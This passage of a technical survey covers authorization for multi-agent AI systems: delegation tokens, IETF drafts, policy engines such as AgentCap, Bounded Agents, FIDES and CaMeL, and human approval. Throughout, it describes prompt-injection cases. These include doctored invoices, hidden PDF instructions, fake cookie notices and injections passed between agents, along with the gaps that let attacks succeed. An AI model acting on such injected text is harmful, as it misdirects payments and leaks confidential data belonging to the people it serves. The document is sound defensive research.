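Dantuluri and Sundi consider the eighth the most important, because the other seven achieve little if a hijacked model can approve its own requests.

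Some of the eight are close to being security requirements. A tester can check the second by requesting a token with wider access than the token it derives from, and the third by copying a token to another computer. But Dantuluri and Sundi set no maximum lifetime for a credential and no deadline for a revocation, so a company would have to choose both limits before anyone could test them.

Revocation also needs a rule for components that several people share. If two employees have each let the lookup model read an invoice, it isn't obvious whether the model should keep its access when one of them withdraws permission. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system in which the shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent grant is still valid.

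None of the eight requirements covers whether a component's reports are true. A lookup model that met all of them could still return the supplier's false account number. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this as a separate problem and say that systems that track where data came from would complement their own.

### Token exchange, macaroons and workload identity

Engineers already have technology for most of this. Token exchange, for example, lets a service trade a token it has received for one that works at the next service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an IETF standard, distinguishes two kinds. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the invoice archive could identify the employee but not the lookup model. With delegation, the token also identifies the program now acting for the user, in a field called "act". Earlier programs are nested inside that field, so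 the token would show the archive that the office assistant had passed the job to the lookup model.

The standard restricts how services can use this record, although it looks like the one the invoice chain lacks. Services must base access decisions on the token's main contents and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as "informational only". The archive therefore could not refuse a request on the grounds that an untrusted agent had handled it earlier. The standard also lets the authorization server decide whether the new token is narrower than the old one. Revoking the old token does not necessarily revoke the new one.

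The delegation record can even be false. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, a draft submitted to the IETF, lists seven ways existing standards fail agents. In one, a service submits two tokens in an exchange, one for the user and one for the agent, but the standard doesn't require the authorization server to check that they belong to the same task. Sweeney warns that an intruder who controls an intermediate service could therefore obtain a properly signed record of a delegation that never happened.

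Macaroons, which date from 2014, do enforce attenuation. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add conditions, known as caveats, and from which nobody can remove them. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a code that nobody can calculate without the key. If K is the archive's secret key, the codes for a macaroon with two caveats are:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token's name)

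s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "this invoice only")

The lookup model receives the name, the two caveats and the last code, s₂. It can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the key for another code. To remove the second caveat it would need s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂. The archive has K, so it can recalculate all the codes and compare the last one with the code it receives.

However, every service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key K, so the outside payment service could create tokens as well as check them. For this reason, Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, another IETF draft, rejects macaroons for chains that cross company boundaries. Biscuit, a similar token, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check one without being able to create it. Asor also objects to Biscuit, but on the much weaker ground that its data format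 and built-in rule language come from outside the IETF's family of standards.

Sender-bound tokens guard against the use of stolen tokens. The token names a cryptographic key, and the caller has to prove that it holds the private half. With mutual TLS, the caller proves this when it opens the connection. With DPoP, a newer method, it signs a proof for each request. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) points out that with mutual TLS the caller's identity can get lost, because many companies have equipment that ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one behind it.

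Binding would have made Drift's tokens useless on the intruder's own computer, but it might not have stopped the theft, because the intruder was inside Drift's cloud environment and could perhaps have taken the private keys too.

The last building block is workload identity, which gives a running program its own identity. The best-known version, SPIFFE, assigns the program a name that looks like a web address and supplies short-lived credentials to prove it. The system can check where the program is running and whether it is the expected software before issuing the credentials, and it replaces them automatically. Kasselman and colleagues contrast this with the fixed keys that many agents use, which work for anyone who has them and are hard to replace. But workload identity establishes only which program is calling, so an office assistant that has just read a malicious email still has a valid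 identity.

### Which standard covers which requirement

Dantuluri and Sundi rated nine standards against their requirements. The nine included the building blocks above as well as OAuth 2.1, MCP's authorization rules and OpenID Connect, which adds logins to OAuth.

| Requirement | Standards that fully provide it | Standards that partly provide it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traceable authority | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, MCP |
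| 2. Attenuation | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, token exchange |
| 3. Credentials bound to their holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
| 4. Short life | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| 5. Key rotation | SPIFFE | None |
| 6. Revocation that reaches every hop | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, macaroons, Biscuit |
| 7. Tamper-evident records | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
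| 8. Decisions outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

None of the nine standards fully provides more than three of the eight items. SPIFFE and macaroons each fully provide a different three, so a company that used both would have six. No standard fully provides the other two, revocation and records.

These ratings are Dantuluri and Sundi's own reading of the standards, which they invite others to check. Two look generous. Token exchange gets full marks for traceable authority even though its record of earlier actors doesn't affect access decisions. OAuth, macaroons and Biscuit get full marks for keeping decisions outside the model, but elsewhere the paper says that this depends on the deployment and that none of the standards requires it. That seems right, since a developer can use OAuth and still let the model decide what to do with the token.

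Their main complaint is that nobody had combined the parts. As of their paper's date, 31 August 2026, they knew of no standard way to create a token at each hop that is narrower in scope than the last, works only for its new holder, expires soon and is checked outside the model. Asor's draft of September 2026 proposes a format for such a token.

### How an instruction becomes a limit

All of this assumes that somebody has stated what the assistant may do. The employee only told it to deal with the inbox.

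In January 2025, when MCP was two months old, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues) proposed a way to record such a grant. The method uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to the other two, contains the limits and expiry of the grant, and can include an address for revoking it. A service that trusts the user's login provider can check all three.

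South and colleagues also conclude that plain language is not reliable enough on its own for writing the limits. It is easy for users and can express subtle wishes, but a phrase like "sensitive data" may mean different things to different readers. They propose having a language model translate the user's wishes into formal rules about resources, such as files and databases, which the user then reviews and corrects. They left tests of how well models do this to future work. As with Progent, the protection depends on the person who approves the rules.

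### The invoice chain with limits attached

Suppose the employee approves two limits. The office assistant may pay suppliers on the approved list up to $500 at a time, and the lookup model may read one invoice for ten minutes.

Asor's draft contains enough rules to work this out. The receiving service goes through eight checks in order and refuses the call at the first failure:

1. Every token in the chain has a valid signature, and the first comes from an issuer that the service trusts.
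2. Each later token contains a fingerprint of the token before it, so nobody can attach it to a different one.
3. The chain is no longer than the first token allows.
4. No token permits more than the one before it.
5. No token has expired.
6. The caller proves that it holds the key named in the last token.
7. None of the tokens is on a list of revoked tokens.
8. The action is within the limits of the last token.

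The fourth check is the attenuation rule. If P is the parent token and C the child made from it, the child's limits must satisfy conditions such as these:

C.amount ≤ P.amount, C.accounts ⊆ P.accounts, C.expiry ≤ P.expiry

The child token must also repeat every limit in the parent, because a missing limit would mean no limit. Giving the assistant separate tokens for payments and reading is therefore simpler. If one token covered both, the lookup model's token would have to repeat the $500 limit, even though the lookup model cannot pay anyone.

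The assistant's payment token allows no further delegation. Its reading token lasts an hour and allows one more hop. The assistant uses the reading token to make a ten-minute token that lets the lookup model read only this supplier's invoice.

| Call | Result | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup model reads the invoice after three minutes. | Allowed | Passes all eight |
| It tries to read another supplier's invoice. | Refused | 8, the action is outside its limits |
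| It tries to read the right invoice after eleven minutes. | Refused | 5, its token has expired |
| It passes its access to a third model, which tries to read the invoice. | Refused | 3, the chain is too long |
| The assistant gives the lookup model a reading token that lasts two hours. | Refused when the lookup model uses it | 4, the child outlasts its parent |
| The assistant adds payments to the lookup model's reading token. | Refused when the lookup model uses it | 4, the parent does not cover payments |
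| A thief uses a copy of the lookup model's token from another computer. | Refused | 6, the thief does not have the key |
| The assistant pays a listed account $420. | Allowed | Passes all eight |
| It tries to pay a listed account $900. | Refused | 8, the amount is over the limit |
| It tries to pay $420 to the account on the doctored invoice. | Refused | 8, the account is not on the list |
| It tries to pay $420 to a listed account after the employee has revoked its token. | Refused, if the payment service has the latest list | 7, the token is revoked |

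As with ScopeGate, the doctored invoice fails because the finance department keeps a list of accounts. The tokens let the payment service see that limit and verify who set it. They cannot catch a payment that is within the limits but still wrong.

Asor designed the checks so that a service can do them without contacting the issuer each time. This is fast and keeps working when the issuer is offline, but a service may accept a revoked token until it next downloads the list, which is why the "if" in the last row matters. Sweeney's draft instead uses a central server that can refuse a revoked token immediately. Asor regards the two approaches as halves of one design and suggests that companies could use both.

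The draft leaves some work for implementers. It defines kinds of limit, such as a maximum or a list of permitted values, but the company and the payment service still have to agree on what to call the amount and the account. They would also need to limit the currency, since a maximum of 500 does not specify one. The draft specifies whose key must have signed the first token, but its checks do not specify this for later tokens. The delegating agent's key is the obvious choice, but two companies that chose differently would reject each other's tokens.

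### Dantuluri and Sundi's broker

Dantuluri and Sundi combine the parts differently. Their enforcement point is a broker of about 160 lines of Python that sits between the agents and the tools. At every hop, it issues a new token that grants no more permissions than the old one and is valid only for the agent that receives it. It also checks and logs every tool call. The tokens resemble macaroons, so only the broker can check them, which is fine as long as every call goes through it.

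They tested it in several ways:

- The broker stopped all four threats that their default runtime had let through.
- It resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a condition from a token or using one made from a revoked token. It also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens.
- In 2,000 simulated delegations, they counted what a compromised sub-agent could do in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. With one broad token for everybody, it could do all 8,100. With the broker, it could do 1.5 on average.
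- Checking a call took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a new token took about 5.4.

The fall from 8,100 to 1.5 is less impressive than it looks, because both numbers follow from the set-up. The shared token permitted everything, and the sub-agents' tasks needed only one or two actions each. In a larger environment the first number would be larger and the second would stay the same. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and consider the stability of the second number the real result. That stability is useful, but it can also be deduced from the rule that tokens never get wider.

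The broker's designers also built the default runtime they compared it with, so the comparison shows that the broker works as intended but not how much it would improve a real company's system. They have not connected it to any of the frameworks they examined, tested it with a live model, or released the code.

The timings are believable because a computer can check a signature and a few conditions quickly. They exclude the time a request takes to reach a broker on another machine, but even that would be short compared with the model's response time. Dantuluri and Sundi expect the main burden to be running the broker and the identity system behind it.

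One attack succeeded, as expected. An attacker who can present the victim's workload identity can use a stolen token. The third requirement is therefore only as strong as the system that issues identities. A company whose agents all run under one shared identity would gain little from sender-bound tokens, because the broker could not distinguish the lookup model from the office assistant.

### AgentCap

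*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026) describes a system that issues a separate token for each tool call. The model outputs a proposed call with a stated purpose. A policy engine that uses no model checks the request against human-written rules. If the request passes, the engine issues a signed token that lasts for seconds, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs.

The sample policy for sending money allows one payment per token, within 30 seconds, and only after the agent has checked the balance. The system also tracks where each value came from and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. In the invoice example, the false account number appears only in the supplier's document and the lookup model's answer, so the system would refuse the payment if both were treated as untrusted. The company would not need a complete list of suppliers,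 as long as the right account number was in some trusted source. However, the system would also refuse to pay an honest supplier whose new account number was not yet in a trusted source.

An agent can pass its token to another agent in the same session. If a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls left, e the expiry time and d the number of further hops allowed, the new token (marked ′) must satisfy:

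a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

This is stricter than Asor's rule in one respect, because the resource has to stay the same. The office assistant could not narrow its access from the whole archive to one invoice. It would have to get a token for that invoice and pass that on.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two public collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with two OpenAI models.

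| Attacks that succeeded | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

This is stronger evidence than the broker's, because real models made the calls and other researchers wrote the attacks. Without any attack, the agents completed only 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks. Progent, the system in which a model drafts the rules, stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but agents under attack finished only 59.6% of their tasks with Progent, compared with 74.9% with AgentCap. People who know the application apparently still write better rules than a model does.

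However, the researchers wrote the rules after reading the benchmark's tools and tasks, whereas a company rarely knows in advance everything its employees will ask for. They ran each test once, and no attacker adapted to the defence. The zeros for GPT-5.4 are also partly due to the model itself. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used values the policy did not protect or sources it had not labelled. The same gaps existed for GPT-5.4, but those attacks evidently failed against it.

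AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which could cause trouble in an office. The score starts at 0.8, and every refused call multiplies it by 0.7. Each normal action then closes one hundredth of the gap to 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. After a single refusal the score is 0.56, and it takes n normal actions to recover, where:

1 − 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.8

The smallest n is 79, so with these settings one mistaken refusal, perhaps over that honest supplier's new account, would stop the assistant from paying anyone until it had completed 79 other actions without incident. A company could choose more lenient settings. The researchers tried 23 combinations, but they measured only how quickly the system shut out a misbehaving agent and whether it still allowed one legitimate request.

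In small tests of delegation, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. AgentCap leaves delegation between agents and servers run by different organisations to future work, so it does not yet solve the third hop, where another company's payment service has to accept the token.

### Whether agents need a new standard

Some identity specialists think existing practice is enough. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, argues that the July revision of MCP added no fundamentally new ideas about authorization. Finding the right authorization server, checking who issued a response, keeping credentials separate and asking for extra permission during a long task are all familiar from OAuth. Tabata concludes that organisations should apply established practice consistently and do not need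 a fundamentally new model.

Tabata is right about those problems, but they all arise between a client, a server and the server that issues tokens. Tabata doesn't discuss how one agent could hand narrower authority to another, which token exchange doesn't adequately support.

Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, makes a stronger case for the same side. Lombardo, an identity specialist at Amazon's cloud division, thinks that the industry has "an assembly gap" and not a gap in its standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and four others, including people from OpenAI and Okta, wrote their IETF draft to show how the parts fit together. Several of its rules would help the invoice chain:

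- The model must never have access to credentials.
- Tools should not forward the tokens they receive.
- A click on "confirm" in the assistant's own window does not count as authorization until an authorization server has turned it into a verifiable grant.
- Within one company's systems, a service can trade its access token for a transaction token that is valid for a single operation. If it is for a $420 payment, nobody can use it for $900.

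But the draft leaves out of scope how an agent's task, usually written in plain language, becomes a list of permissions, and what form a company's written policy takes. The office assistant lacks these two things most. Lombardo also concedes some gaps in the standards themselves, such as how to get a person's approval in the middle of a task. A newer draft addresses that gap by letting the service that receives a request demand approval for the particular operation, which would suit a payment service well.

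Some of the existing standards are also unfinished. The document list of the IETF's workload identity group, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, showed seven specifications in June 2026, all still drafts. SPIFFE, however, is already in wide use.

By the OAuth working group's meeting on 1 June, George Fletcher had counted 32 drafts about agents in six months, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Seven of them were about how delegation should work. The 32 were more than Fletcher could read, even with help from Claude. Another participant complained of seeing many solutions without agreement on the problem.

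Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and each version expires after six months, so a draft's existence shows only that somebody wants the change. The following are individual proposals that no working group is known to have adopted:

- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object that the "act" field records who took part but not what limits applied at each hop, and that the delegating agent never confirms the record. Their draft expires on 8 December 2026.
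- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to record the chain of actors, which differ in how much they disclose. Theirs expires on 17 December.
- Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing mechanisms suit a single organisation and a few hops, and sets out requirements for the rest. It expires in March 2027, as does Asor's. Sweeney's expires in January.
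- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to describe who is acting for whom. This version expired on 1 November.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, address the seventh requirement, because today's logs often record isolated events and not who delegated what. This version expired on 19 November.

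The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has got further. According to the IETF's notes on a July meeting in Vienna, most of those who spoke about it were in favour, although one thought it confused definitions. The workload identity group has since adopted it, which means the group has agreed to work on it, and by 9 September a version under the group's own name had replaced the original. It is not yet a standard, and its last individual version was meant to be informational.

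The two camps are closer than they sound. Asor's draft uses no new cryptography and builds on OAuth, and Dantuluri and Sundi agree that the parts are mature. Aaron Parecki of Okta co-wrote both the Kasselman and Liu drafts. Dick Hardt took a more radical view at the June meeting, saying that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. He has developed an alternative called AAuth, which had three deployments at the time. Kasselman replied, in effect, that both views could be right on different timescales, since companies need help with the OAuth systems they have now and replacing them could take nearly a decade.

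Attenuation itself is also open to objection because, as one participant remarked at the Vienna meeting, authority does not always narrow when a request crosses from one organisation to another. The payment service, for example, needs access to banking systems that the employee never had. The rule makes sense for what the employee's request may cause, but the service will always have other powers of its own and must keep them separate from what the request permits, as Tymshare's compiler should have done.

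Existing practice is probably enough for the first two hops. The company runs the office assistant and can choose a lookup-model supplier that accepts its tokens, so it can use a broker or a system like AgentCap without waiting for the IETF. The payment service has thousands of other customers and won't support a private format for each. Until a common format exists, the company can check the $500 limit in its own software before sending the request, but the payment service will receive only a valid credential and an amount.

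## When every call is permitted but the combination does harm

Suppose the payment service did accept such tokens, and every hop of the invoice chain checked them. The office assistant is allowed to read confidential contracts, because it answers suppliers' questions about them, and it is allowed to send email. A supplier then sends a message that gets the assistant to read a competitor's contract and email it to the supplier. Both calls are within the assistant's limits. The tokens correctly show that the employee delegated both powers, but they contain no rule against using one after the other.

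Narrower tokens make this less likely, but they can't prevent it when a task needs both permissions. Kale's SC Media commentary *After the identity fix* describes a similar case, in which a hidden instruction in a PDF leads an agent to change a customer's email address and reset the password. Every credential is valid, but nobody requested these actions.

The harm doesn't require an attacker either. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a summary for executives using a salary spreadsheet and public industry figures, then emails it to a distribution list. Each call is authorized, but confidential salary data leaves the company. The paper calls this "permission laundering". *ToolGuardian* (2026), which compared three ways of enforcing rules on tool calls, found that combinations of calls were harder to check than single calls.

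### Scopes with forbidden combinations

Muruaga's solution in *Bounded Agents* is to make forbidden combinations part of the permission. A scope has four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources an agent may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X lists pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. When one agent delegates to another, software outside the model combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

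S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A permission survives only if both scopes contain it, whereas a prohibition survives if either does. Here is how this might work when the office assistant delegates to the lookup model:

| | Office assistant | Lookup model's role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Invoices, contracts | Invoices, price lists | Invoices |
| Action types | Read, send outside, pay | Read, send outside, delete | Read, send outside |
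| Data classes | Internal, confidential | Public, internal | Internal |
| Forbidden pairs | Read + send outside | Read + delete | Both pairs |

The lookup model may now read invoices or send messages outside the company, but not both in the same session. Once the model has read an invoice, the software blocks any outgoing message. The rule about deleting also remains, but it has no effect because the lookup model can't delete anything.

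Forbidding pairs of action types doesn't prevent every harmful combination. An agent could read a file, write its contents somewhere else and then send them on internally, and forbidding any two of these steps together might block ordinary work. Muruaga's software can therefore also forbid sequences of three or more action types.

### Six checks and two theorems

Before each action, a policy engine outside the model applies six checks and refuses the action if any of them fails:

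1. The agent has a verifiable identity in the delegation chain.
2. The action is within the agent's scope, completes no forbidden combination, and stays within budgets for such things as cost and irreversible effects.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can reuse it in another session.
4. If the action is irreversible, far-reaching or sensitive enough to exceed a set score, it has a single-use approval for those exact values.
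5. The audit log is available. If the engine can't record the action, the action doesn't run.
6. The action fits a description of the task that the person starting the session supplied beforehand.

Muruaga proves two theorems about this design. The first is that the resources a compromised agent can affect never increase from one delegation to the next. It assumes that scopes only narrow, that each agent inherits the budget already spent, and that the company rates the potential damage to each resource consistently. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the damage shrinks, because an agent could pass on its whole scope.

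The second theorem states that no series of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. It assumes that every such outcome requires at least one pair of action types on X, the list of forbidden pairs, that the engine checks actions one at a time, and that X stays fixed during the session. Under these assumptions, the engine would refuse whichever action completed the pair. The proof is correct, but whoever writes the list has the hard task of including a required pair for every prohibited outcome. When Muruaga removed one pair in a test on the InjecAgent attack collection, the rate of successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

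The task description can also lift the ban on a pair of action types if it explicitly authorizes both. Without this exception, nobody could ask an assistant to read a report and email it to a client. But the exception removes the protection from tasks that need both types of action, such as the invoice chain, where the company wants the assistant to read invoices and then pay them. The company has to allow the pair for the assistant to do its job, and the doctored payment can then go through. Muruaga leaves checks on individual values, such as account numbers, to other software.

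### What the tests of Bounded Agents found

A defence can look better than it is if the model in the test refuses the attack on its own. To avoid this, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as though the attacker already controlled the model. The test covered 609 task-and-attack pairs from the AgentDojo collection, in four domains.

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with them |
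|---|---|---|
| Leaking data or money | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% in every domain |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

This design works best against leaks, because they usually take two steps, reading and sending, and Muruaga had forbidden that combination. But destruction and manipulation may take only one step. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 12 created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment, all during tasks that legitimately involved the same type of action. The other four deleted files, which was possible because the list did not forbid deleting after reading.

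Muruaga considers neither cause a core limitation. That is fair for the four deletions, which one more pair would have stopped, but the other 14 result from judging actions by type. Creating a meeting is a "write" action whether the user or the attacker wants it. The InjecAgent results show the same pattern. The engine blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks still succeeded, as single actions within the agent's scope.

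The full evaluation has 3,154 instances, but this total counts some material twice because the 609 combinations come from the same pool as 949 others that Muruaga used to measure usefulness. The evaluation also includes 43 variants of attacks that Muruaga designed. Of the 24 variants that aimed at a prohibited outcome, one succeeded, by reading in one session and sending in another. This is a serious gap for an assistant that handles the same inbox every day, because an attacker can wait for a later session.

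Across the 949 combinations, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a task completion rate 13.9 percentage points lower in the strict setting, where the engine refused every action that needed approval. The rate was 8.6 points lower when a simulated person approved actions that had failed only the approval check. Banking tasks had the largest drop in the strict setting, at 18.8 points, while tasks in the workplace chat app Slack had the largest drop with simulated approval, at 13.0 points. Completion of travel tasks fell by 4.0 points in the strict setting and did not fall with simulated approval.

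Progent, with hand-written rules for single calls, also stopped every attack in Muruaga's comparison, and its users' tasks succeeded slightly more often. This benchmark therefore doesn't show that rules about combinations work better than careful rules about single calls.

### Labels that travel with the data

Muruaga's pairs depend on whether an agent has read something, regardless of what it is about to send. An assistant that had opened a contract couldn't email a supplier, even to say thank you. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data and checks the labels before the data is sent anywhere.

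FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses two kinds of label. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything the agent makes from several pieces of data takes the stricter label of each kind. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a price list, the permitted readers of a summary of both are:

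{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

The assistant could email this summary to Ben but not to a supplier. For actions such as payments, FIDES can also require that no untrusted data influenced the decision to act.

If the model that plans the work reads one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards becomes untrusted. FIDES therefore stores such text in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text when necessary. Both FIDES and CaMeL, another system from 2025, build on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a program from the user's request before anything reads outside text. An injected email can then change a value in the program but can't add a step.

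Fixing the steps in advance is not enough, however. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attackers couldn't add actions to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could lead the agent to a malicious website through a branch already in the plan. In the invoice example, the plan would be to read the email, look up the account and pay it, and the agent would follow that plan exactly while paying the doctored account number. The company would still need a policy that blocks payments to account numbers from untrusted sources.

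### CaMeL in a chain of agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its guarantee does not automatically extend to a chain. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction, and correctly treated them as untrusted. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and also emailed the data to an outsider.

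The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The instruction must not depend on any tool's output. Everything that does goes into the variables, which the receiving planner can't read. The invoice chain lacks this kind of separation between the office assistant and the lookup model.

In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against separately protected agents had crossed from one agent to the next in this way. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn against taking this as general immunity because stronger attacks exist.

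Jiang and colleagues' ChainCaps also works across several tools. It sits between an agent and its MCP servers, and gives each value a budget, the set of destinations the value may still reach. If a tool t makes y from the values x₁ to xₖ, the new budget is:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the widest budget that the company allows for the results of tool t. The rule resembles IPC Inspection on Android, which reduced an app's permissions to those it shared with the sender of a message. ChainCaps attaches the limit to the data, so the limit also applies to replies, which IPC Inspection did not restrict.

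### Tasks completed and other costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tests an adapted version of CaMeL. The results for that version are in the table with those of the other systems.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | None | 41–59%, depending on the domain, compared with 70–99% for an unprotected agent |
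| CaMeL, as tested in *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97, compared with 59 for SecureClaw |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | About 25 percentage points fewer than unprotected agents, or 14 for the two strongest models |
| ChainCaps | 0–4.8%, depending on the model | 96–100% |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the table isn't a ranking. ChainCaps appears to interfere little with harmless tasks, but its designers measured this on only 26 of them. On a harder set, it wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% when it cleared its records between tasks. It also depends on someone writing descriptions of each tool. In one test, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% when the descriptions were naive.

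A careful company might want to block some of the lost tasks. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payments because the file is untrusted. Costa and colleagues count this as intended behavior. They are right about security, but the office assistant's job also includes paying bills from documents.

Switching on CaMeL's policies also halves the number of banking tasks it completes, according to Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) in *The LLMbda Calculus*. Without the policies, CaMeL still fixes the agent's steps in advance but doesn't restrict where data goes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an unprotected agent on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

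The tracking can miss leaks. Garby and colleagues found that a program could reveal whether a bank balance was above some amount by leaving a variable unchanged, because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs that its tracking is sound. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) describes a problem that is harder to solve in ordinary software: a model can pass on information by paraphrasing it, making a decision based on it, or storing it in memory for a later session.

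### Human approval as the fallback

When a rule blocks a useful action, most of these systems can ask a person to approve it. The person may know things that no label records, such as that the supplier phoned last week about its new bank account. But people approve many requests without reading them.

The largest study is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's programming agent. Users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans they were shown. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

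The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the figures to support a change to its product, in which a model now reviews commands instead of the user. That model blocked 89% of the same commands, clearly more than the testers did, but Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Other evidence suggests that frequent requests wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking about more actions can make a system less safe, because a tired reviewer is more likely to approve a harmful one.

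Combinations are especially hard to review because the request a reviewer sees may look harmless. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the invoice totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval request and made 12 decisions.

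| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

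A company that followed OWASP's draft rule, which requires approval requests to show the complete details of an action, would reach only the second row. Adding the history helped further because the fault lay in where the file had come from. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best version, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they had reason to be alert because half of the requests they saw were harmful. An accounts clerk who sees one forged invoice a year would probably do worse.

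One response is to ask for approval less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that the planner considers the rules when choosing its steps. With this change, one model finished 59.1% of tasks without any approval, up from 50.1%. Another needed 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, down from 36.8.

The system needs fewer approvals partly because the user can endorse a document once, so an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. This also makes a careless click more harmful. An employee who endorsed the supplier's email and invoice would also mark the false account number as trusted, and the system would then have no basis for flagging the payment.

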